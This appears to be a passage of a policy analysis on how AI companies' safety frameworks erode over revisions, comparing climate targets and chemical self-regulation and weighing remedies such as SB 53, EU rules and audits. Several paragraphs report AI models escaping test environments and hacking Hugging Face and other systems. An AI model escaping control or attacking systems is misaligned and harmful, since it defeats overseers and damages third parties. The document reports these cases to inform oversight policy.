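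The formula assumes the same loss rate for every revision, but actual rates range from 2% in two of xAI's revisions to 81% in Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to 3.0. Google DeepMind's rate was 52% in one revision and 15% in the next. If we treat each revision as a single observation, the average loss rate is 41%, with a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 58%. The share of commitments surviving two revisions could then range from 17% to 59%.

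The twelve revisions also exclude most of Anthropic's smaller revisions, which came with a redline. Zhu traced one of these separately, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that Anthropic had weakened four of 60 existing commitments and added one. If the four untraced redlined revisions were similar, the overall hazard would fall to about 30%. They may not have been, because one of them contained the security exception of May 2025.

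A "lost" commitment may still offer a lot of protection. Zhu's 230 lost commitments include 53 that became stricter in one way and looser in another. Without those 53, the hazard is 33%. Outright removal is much rarer. In the eight revisions that came with the company's own account of the changes, companies removed 31 of 361 commitments, or 9%.

Only eight of the 230 were relocations, so they hardly affect the result, but moving a commitment to another document can weaken it. For example, Anthropic's old policy promised security tests by "expert red-teamers who are industry-renowned". The passage that now covers this, in a separate compliance document, says the company regularly tests its controls and has them independently reviewed.

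Commitments also differ in how fragile they are. Suppose that half are fragile, with a hazard of 80% at each revision, and half are sturdy, with a hazard of 6%. The average hazard at the first revision is still 43%, but most of the fragile commitments are gone by the second, so 46% of all commitments survive both.

| Assumption | Lost in one revision | Intact after two |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve revisions, equal hazard | 43% | 33% |
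| Half fragile, half sturdy | 43% in the first | 46% |
| Mixed changes count as intact | 33% | 45% |
| Untraced redlined revisions resemble version 3.1 | 30% | 49% |
| Only outright removals count as losses | 9% | 84% |

These rates apply only if the company revises its framework. A forecast for the coming year therefore has to multiply the chance of a revision by the chance that a revision removes the commitment. If a company has a 70% chance of revising its framework, a 43% hazard gives each commitment about a 30% chance of being lost. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA had each published only one version when Zhu collected the documents. Statisticians call such cases censored, because the loss may still come after the observation ends.

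Companies also vary widely in how often they revise their frameworks. Naver took two years to publish its second version, while Anthropic published four small revisions between April and July 2026. The European Union's code of practice may make revisions more frequent because it requires signatories to reassess their frameworks at least every twelve months.

### What happened to expired climate targets

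Companies have made voluntary promises about the climate for much longer than about AI. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 companies with targets to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Each target ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of the company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought.

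Of these companies, 633 (61%) met the target and 88 (9%) missed it. The other 320 (31%) had disclosed no outcome by 2021. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives Finnair as an example. In 2020, the airline's financial statements no longer mentioned its target for that year, and it had set new targets for 2025 and 2045.

A disappearance isn't always erosion, since some of the companies had replaced their old target with a more ambitious one. But where a missing target set an absolute level of emissions, Jiang and colleagues could work out the result from the company's own data, and 63% of those targets would have failed. If that rate held for all 320 companies with missing targets, about 28% of all the companies studied fell short, compared with the 9% that visibly failed.

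Companies faced few consequences for missing a target. The news media covered only three of the 88 failures and none of the disappearances. Jiang and colleagues found no significant effect on share prices, media sentiment or environmental ratings, although announcing a target had improved media sentiment and ratings.

The two exceptions were FedEx and Kraft Heinz, whose shares fell by about 4% and 6% relative to the market around the time of news reports about their failures. Both had admitted missing the target, so companies that report honestly may suffer more than those that drop a target without saying so.

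Failed and missing targets together make up 39% of the total. The similarity to the 43% for AI commitments means little, because the 39% describes how promises ended, while the 43% describes changes in wording.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry offers a closer parallel. Its trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. In the programme's first decade, the association expelled nobody for falling short.

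*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of the chemical industry's self-regulation programme cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. The study used official emissions reports from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size making similar products. Members polluted more than comparable firms when the programme began, and then improved more slowly.

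That difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* points out that this check relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

Companies chose whether to join, which makes it hard to compare members with non-members. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) therefore uses factors that would make a company more likely to join without directly affecting pollution at a given plant. For example, pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, but it shouldn't change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana. The study covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%.

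*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two researchers, found the opposite for accidents. Membership cut them by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69%. A second method gave a reduction of only 0.66, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The results for accidents and pollution may differ because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. If so, AI companies are more likely to keep commitments to protect their model weights from ordinary thieves than commitments to hold back a profitable model.

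In 2005, Responsible Care began requiring certification by outsiders. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 facilities before and after the change and found no significant effect on accidents. Measuring any effect on pollution would require a separate study.

These studies can't show how quickly commitments erode, because they measured pollution and accidents rather than whether companies kept each promise. But they cast doubt on whether a shared promise is enough. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's self-regulation, in which an industry body could report a failing plant to a regulator with the power to shut it down.

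### How earlier forecasts turned out

In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard their responsible scaling policies "once they become inconvenient", as Gallagher recounts. They argued that the investors and computing suppliers who fund and supply expensive training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns.

Much of what followed fits Hermle and Leicht's prediction. OpenAI and Google DeepMind made some safeguards depend on their rivals' conduct, xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty, and Anthropic removed its promise to pause. But the number of companies with a safety framework rose from five to twelve after the prediction, and OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted costly delays in 2026. Hermle and Leicht were right about the direction of change for several important promises, but they overgeneralized about what investors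 would tolerate. They also set no date and didn't define what counted as discarding a policy, so nobody can score the prediction properly.

After Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, many observers expected the company to put some effort into safety but not to do anything that would interfere much with its business plans, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's decision in November to delay pretraining by at least six weeks is evidence against that expectation, if the company described the delay accurately.

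Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the same rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Naver all published revisions in the next five months. They weakened, removed or relocated 52 of 153 commitments (34%), compared with 46% in the earlier revisions, including Anthropic's. Erosion did not accelerate overall, although xAI and Naver each lost at least half of their commitments. Four revisions are too few to show how much Anthropic's example contributed, and some of them were probably under way before February.

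Prediction markets have covered narrower questions, such as whether Anthropic's security promises would lead it to stop scaling for a month or more. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, the price implied an 11% chance of this, down from 21% earlier. But Anthropic could also change the promises, and in May 2025 it loosened part of its security standard instead. A useful forecast has to cover the chance that a company will rewrite a commitment as well as the chance that it will comply.

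Another Manifold market gave a 4% chance that at least one of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic would announce before 2026 that it was pausing its largest training runs for safety. OpenAI announced a partial pause in August 2026, more than seven months after the deadline. The low estimate seems to have been right for the period it covered, but it would have been a poor guide to the following year.

### What puts a commitment at risk

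Five features could plausibly make a commitment more likely to erode. The climate study has data on three of them, but the data show only associations and come from another industry. The only evidence for the other two is individual cases.

| Feature | Data from climate targets (Jiang and colleagues) | Cases at AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Costly to keep | 34% of targets disappeared in high-emitting industries, 25% in others | Anthropic dropped promises to pause and, in some cases, to delete weights it couldn't secure |
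| Binds one company alone | None | Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind added or widened exceptions for competitors |
| Hard to observe | Mixed | Outsiders rarely see lapses |
| Vaguely worded | None | OpenAI and Google disputed what their own rules required |
| Close to binding | Companies whose targets disappeared had more often been behind schedule | Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before applying it |

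An ambitious commitment isn't necessarily an expensive one, and Jiang and colleagues found no link between how ambitious a target was and whether the company failed to meet it. Companies also seem to drop targets well before the deadline, since only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020, the deadline year. An observer who waits until a commitment is about to apply may therefore be too late.

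The evidence on visibility is mixed. Targets disappeared less often at companies whose emissions received more media coverage, but more often in countries that required environmental disclosure (34%, compared with 22% elsewhere). Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under pressure may find it easier to let a target disappear than to report missing it. Those countries differ in many other ways, so the disclosure rules may not be the cause.

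Vague wording probably increases the risk of a lapse but reduces the risk of a rewrite. Google can keep the phrase "material increase in performance" indefinitely because it decides what the phrase means. A company that finds a number inconvenient has to change it, because numbers are harder to reinterpret.

Zhu observes that companies repeatedly remove the numbers from their capability thresholds and testing triggers. Besides DeepMind's deleted "2x", Anthropic dropped a rule calling for a full assessment when a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold. Naver had aimed to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if performance increased sixfold, but replaced that rule with separate criteria for context, use and impact. Zhu chose these as examples and didn't compare commitments with and without numbers, but anyone could do so using the published coding.

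### Four predictions

The following predictions use Zhu's definitions and start from 5 December 2026. The probabilities are judgements, informed by the rates above where possible.

- **Most revisions will still weaken more than they strengthen (80%).** Of the next five revisions by any of the twelve companies, at least three will weaken, remove or relocate more existing commitments than they strengthen. Nine of the twelve in Zhu's main analysis did. If each new revision independently had the same 75% chance, the probability would be 90%, but companies copy one another, so it should be lower. The prediction is void if they publish fewer than five by the end of 2027.
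- **Commitments with numbers will fare worse (60%).** Across the same five revisions, companies will weaken or remove a larger share of the commitments that contain a number than of those that don't. The opposite result would count against the idea that precise rules invite rewriting.
- **Anthropic will weaken or remove one of its two remaining promises to delay by 31 December 2027 (35%).** Both concern AI that could double the pace of progress, a threshold the company said in November that it had met. Four small revisions at version 3.1's 7% rate would alone give a particular promise a 25% chance of loss, and a larger rewrite would add to that. But Anthropic judges for itself whether it is clearly ahead or whether its rivals' safeguards are strong, so it may never need to change the wording.
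- **Anthropic will publish another Risk Report by 28 February 2027 (90%).** Its policy requires one every three to six months, and the last known one came out in August 2026. Publishing a report costs far less than stopping work on a model, and anyone can see whether it appears. A missed deadline would count heavily against the view that cheap, visible commitments last.

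## What could slow the erosion?

Independent checks have the best evidence behind them, because in several industries they have exposed lapses that companies' own reports missed. Fines can give a company a reason to keep its promises, and requiring companies to list every change would make weakened commitments easier to see. But neither stops a company from openly lowering its own standards. Preventing that would require governments to set a minimum or rivals to accept the same limits.

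Almost all of the evidence comes from outside the AI industry, so the grades below are judgements about how far it supports each remedy.

| Remedy | Form of erosion it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for breaking a published framework | Lapse in practice | Weak |
| Duty to list every material change | Weakening of the text | Moderate for revealing changes, none for preventing them |
| Outside audit | Lapse in practice, compliance on paper | Moderate |
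| Protection for staff who report lapses | Lapse in practice, compliance on paper | Weak |
| Notice before a commitment is loosened | Weakening of the text | None |
| Minimum standards set by government | Weakening of the text | Weak |
| Agreements between rivals | Weakening of the text under competition | Weak |
| Feedback, goals and staff ownership | Lapse in routine work | Good in hospitals, conjecture at AI companies |

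### What California requires

California's *SB 53* (2025) has made companies' own frameworks legally enforceable since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

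California's attorney general can sue a company for up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or report a serious incident, or makes a misleading statement about its compliance. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time.

The law therefore deals mainly with lapses in practice. It does much less to stop companies from weakening the text, because a company can drop a commitment, explain why, and then comply with what remains. It also gives companies a new reason to drop commitments, since they can't be fined for breaking a promise they have deleted.

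The fines are also small. OpenAI's revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 works out at about $1 million every 20 minutes. Amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but even that would have been little more than three hours' revenue. The publicity from a lawsuit might worry a company more than the fine.

#### The escape that the law didn't cover

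In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped and hacked Hugging Face. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, losing control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to theft of a model's weights or other unauthorised access to them. The other reportable incidents are harm from a catastrophe and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

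The Assembly's analysis shows that amendments had limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. This threshold excludes near misses, which are the most useful warnings about catastrophes that haven't happened yet. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, told Pho's outlet that the state should have kept his earlier, broader bill, which the governor vetoed.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. The company wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen security throughout development. It would define a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise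 its confidential information.

That definition would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. It wouldn't cover a company skipping a biological weapons test or giving outside testers three days instead of 20, so the proposal would do little about most kinds of lapse.

### What Europe requires

The EU's code of practice requires more than California does when a company revises its framework. According to Zhu, signatories must assess their framework at least every 12 months and attach a changelog to each update, saying how and why the framework changed. They must give the update to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, within five business days.

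Companies choose whether to sign the code, but the AI Act behind it is binding. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At OpenAI's recent rate of revenue, the maximum fine would be about $800 million.

On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, which could exclude such tests. Even if the investigations go ahead, they will concern the escapes rather than changes to safety frameworks, so they may reveal little about how strictly the Commission will enforce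 the rules on those changes.

### Why a justification doesn't reveal what changed

Suppose a company replaces quarterly tests with annual ones, stops using outside testers and adds a new security measure. It says it is "streamlining evaluation to focus on the most serious risks". This justification may be sincere, but nobody could tell from it that the company now tests a quarter as often.

Anthropic's long justification for version 3.0 had this problem. According to Zhu, it never mentioned that the company had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

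The EU's changelog is better in principle because it must explain how the framework changed as well as why. But a company could comply by writing "we made our safeguard requirements less prescriptive", without identifying which commitments changed.

Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form readers can check against the text. A redline would satisfy this duty, although it can bury the important edits among hundreds of trivial ones. A more useful format would be a table with the old wording, the new wording, the direction of the change and the reason for it. The AI Office doesn't need a new law to find out how much companies leave out of their changelogs, because it already receives every signatory's updates and can compare the two.

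A complete list of changes would show outsiders how a company had revised its commitments, but the company could still weaken any of them. For example, Anthropic's redline of May 2025 showed the exception in its security standard, and the exception still took effect.

### Outside audit

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) concludes that companies are less likely to comply fully with security rules if no independent party checks. The researchers studied seven American systems for enforcing such rules, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals, health care and electricity, and interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity.

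Two examples offer good support for having outsiders check whether companies keep their safety commitments. American health regulators at first relied mainly on organisations to assess their own protection of patients' records. When the regulators audited a sample, they found widespread violations, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards. The Department of Defense let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found that contractors had not consistently put the required controls in place, and some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication. Many contractors now need an outside assessment before they can win a contract.

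An independent check found things to be much worse than the official record showed, as with the surgical checklists in Adelaide. The evidence that audits then improve security is weaker. Mitch and colleagues couldn't say which system works best, because there is little public information about how secure the regulated companies are.

#### How audits fail

Auditors can also miss problems or run out of time. In the payment card industry, some scanning tools used to certify companies missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws received certificates. The health department's investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and data breaches rose sharply. Delays in approving cloud computing providers led some federal agencies to use unapproved ones. An audit programme for AI companies would need a secure budget, or the audits themselves could erode.

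Nuclear regulators partly make up for a shortage of inspectors by requiring plants to report performance figures and security events, then sending inspectors to the plants with repeated or serious problems. An AI regulator could similarly use late reports and missing tests to decide which company to examine first. But a company could escape attention by filing false reports that show no problems, so some inspections should be random.

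Most of the systems in the RAND study used penalties sparingly. A company that failed an audit usually had to produce a plan to fix the problem by a set date, and regulators kept the harshest measures for serious or repeated violations. This approach could make staff at AI companies more willing to show auditors a problem, because the first consequence would be a deadline rather than a fine.

#### Who chooses the auditor?

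California has recently passed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors with standards for their independence, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A California State Assembly analysis of a bill on AI auditors describes procedures for suspending auditors or removing them from the register. These procedures matter because auditors who depend on AI companies for work have a reason to be lenient.

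A federal bill that Anthropic drafted would offer less protection against this. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would let companies pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but the draft had no licensing or standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI argued that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. A ban on paying for a particular result wouldn't prevent this, because a company could choose a more lenient evaluator next time. A public body could reduce the problem by assigning the evaluators.

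Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. Amodei wants the law to require them. An evaluator who works inside a company for months is more likely to notice compliance that exists only on paper than one who reads its documents for a week. But embedded evaluators may come to depend on the company's goodwill, and for now Anthropic can end the arrangement.

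### Protecting staff who report lapses

An employee who sees a colleague skip a test may be the only person able to expose it. SB 53 bans retaliation against certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a serious danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the authorities or a manager. A company that breaks its own framework can be penalized under SB 53, so these employees are probably protected if they report a skipped test that the framework required.

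Large companies must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. If an employee goes to court and shows that their report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove that it would have taken the same action without the report.

But these protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. Lawmakers removed contractors altogether, and an engineer on a product team who notices that a launch went ahead without its tests might not be covered.

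The gap for employees is smaller than it looks, because SB 53 leaves in place California's general whistleblower law, which covers any employee who reports a legal violation. The gap is more serious for contractors, particularly if a company uses them for safety testing.

The case for these protections rests mostly on common sense, since there is no good evidence on how many more lapses they would reveal at an AI company. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the reports received. A low number of reports could mean that companies have few lapses or that staff are afraid to speak, and a confidential staff survey would help show which.

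### Notice before a commitment is loosened

California's law gives companies up to 30 days after a change to their commitments to explain it publicly. Neither that law nor the EU code, as Zhu describes them, requires advance notice. A notice rule might require companies to publish any weakening of a commitment 60 days before it takes effect, but let them strengthen one immediately.

Requiring 60 days' notice would have made a difference in May 2025, when Anthropic published its security exception only eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. The original standard would still have applied at the launch. Anthropic would have had to meet it, delay the model, or openly break its rule, and outsiders would have learned which it chose.

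Notice periods have drawbacks too. A company might discover that a requirement makes its systems less secure and need to change it at once. The rule could allow emergency changes that expire after 30 days unless the company completes the normal process. Companies might also publish vague plans to loosen many commitments in case they need to, so the notice should contain the exact new wording.

There is no direct evidence that advance notice of changes would slow erosion. Notice would give critics, staff and regulators time to object, but they would still need some influence over the company to prevent a change. It also would not stop changes that a company plans well in advance and is willing to defend.

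### A minimum that companies can't rewrite

In November 2026, experts advising California recommended that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards. Companies would need independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state would be able to order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI. The state would have to turn these recommendations into law.

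A minimum standard is the most direct way to limit how far companies can weaken the text of their commitments, because a company could rewrite only what goes beyond the minimum. The history of the American electricity grid suggests that such a standard may have to be compulsory. The industry body that set the grid's reliability standards could not enforce them, and some companies didn't fully comply. The body itself asked for legal powers, which it received in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout.

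Laws can weaken too. SB 53 lost most of its maximum fine before it passed, and it doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on the most powerful models, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a federal government intent on removing rules it considers burdensome.

Anthropic's leaked bill of October 2026 would have overridden some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It would also have made it hard for the government to block a model. The Commerce Department would have had to convince a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk that a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

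Critics considered this weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The following month, Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the general pace of development. Such a law would constrain Anthropic's rivals as well as Anthropic, but how much depends on the details of an eventual bill.

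### Agreements that bind rivals together

Companies could also agree on minimum requirements among themselves. Mitch and colleagues found that common requirements can reduce the competitive disadvantage of investing in security if each company trusts that its rivals face the same rules. The payment card industry created its own security standard after widespread fraud, without waiting for the government.

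Card companies had a stronger reason to co-operate than AI companies do, because one careless shop can damage trust in everyone's cards, whereas a careless AI company may win customers from a careful one. But AI companies do have some shared interest in preventing serious accidents, because an accident at any one of them could bring strict regulation for all.

Amodei thinks competition can raise safety standards as well as lower them. When a safety practice leads recruits to choose Anthropic, he has them tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This pressure may well encourage cheap, attractive practices, though his account is the only evidence for it. The pressure seems unlikely to persuade a rival to give up months of revenue.

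In a workable agreement, each company would probably promise to keep a safeguard as long as an outside body confirms that the others are keeping it too. One of Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay already resembles this, since it applies when all its close competitors can show strong safeguards. But Anthropic decides whether they have done so. If an independent body decided instead, companies would find it harder to use a rival's supposed carelessness as an excuse.

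### What hospital practices might look like at an AI company

Feedback, goals and staff ownership address lapses in routine work, such as incomplete tests or slow responses to alerts, but they wouldn't stop a board from rewriting a safety threshold. The hospital evidence for them ranges from a randomised trial of feedback with goals to a single uncontrolled programme of staff ownership in Beirut. Every application to AI companies in the table is conjecture.

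| Hospital practice | Possible version at an AI company | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent feedback with a plan for correcting lapses | After each release, the team sees which promised tests it finished and agrees how to fix any gaps | Releases are much rarer than handwashing |
| A clear numerical goal | Complete every required test at least five days before the launch decision | Staff may shorten tests to meet the date |
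| Staff check their colleagues | Randomly chosen engineers from other teams watch one test per release | They may lack the expertise to judge it |
| Leaders follow the rules visibly | The executive who approves a launch presents the failed and missing tests in person | An executive committed to the launch may play them down |

A company could test the first of these cheaply by choosing at random which teams get feedback first, as the English and Welsh hand hygiene trial did with hospitals, and having somebody outside those teams measure how many tests they complete. With only a few teams, the result would be uncertain, but it would be better evidence than a hospital study.

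Letting auditors examine the chief executive's decisions as readily as a junior tester's would be the closest equivalent, for a company's leaders, to senior doctors letting nurses watch them insert lines.

### Could these remedies backfire?

Making promises binding may lead companies to promise less. Under SB 53, breaking any specific commitment could be a violation, so a cautious lawyer would advise a company to write fewer. Gallagher describes Anthropic's legal compliance document as thinner than its main policy, which fits this worry. The electricity industry offers another warning. A review found that the cybersecurity standards written by the industry's own body didn't fully cover recognised best practice.

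This objection works well against SB 53 as it stands, because the law lists ten subjects that a framework must address but sets no required level of protection for any of them. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (2026), treats the amount of detail that frameworks need as something California still has to decide. If the state required specific thresholds and tests, companies would have less room to be vague. Less ambitious commitments may also be worth accepting, since an enforceable promise to run five tests can protect people better than an unenforceable promise to run ten.

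Monitoring could also displace people's own motivation. If engineers start testing carefully because an auditor is coming, they may stop caring about tests that no auditor checks. The result from the hospital wards that removed their electronic badges is a reason to take this seriously, although it came from only a few wards and had other possible explanations. A cybersecurity expert told Mitch and colleagues that detailed rules can encourage organisations to treat security as a "check-the-box" exercise.

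Companies can reduce the danger by not introducing monitoring that they can't sustain, because the problem in the hospitals appeared when monitoring stopped. Auditors can also help staff solve problems rather than only report them, as they did in many of the systems in the RAND study. It is unknown whether this would preserve motivation at an AI company. But if staff are already skipping steps, not monitoring them is a poor way to protect their sense of responsibility.

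Finally, rules can become outdated. The government did not update its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants for more than a decade, and some plants found that it no longer applied to them. AI changes much faster than chemical plants do. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 would be hard to keep up to date as a federal law, and that federal agencies should have the power to set standards instead. California requires a yearly review of the law's key definitions from 2027, but legislators don't have to act on it.

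One solution is for commitments to specify the required result and let the method change. The payment card standard allows a company to replace a required measure if it can show that the alternative meets the same security objective. This is close to the function test for telling adaptation from erosion, except that the company has to satisfy an assessor. Judging an alternative takes more expertise than checking a list, and a weak assessor might accept a poor substitute.

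Regular review dates would also help, as long as the old rule stays in force until a replacement is ready. The chemical plant programme's legal authority, for example, ran out in 2023, and the government can no longer enforce any of its standards, including those that still made sense.
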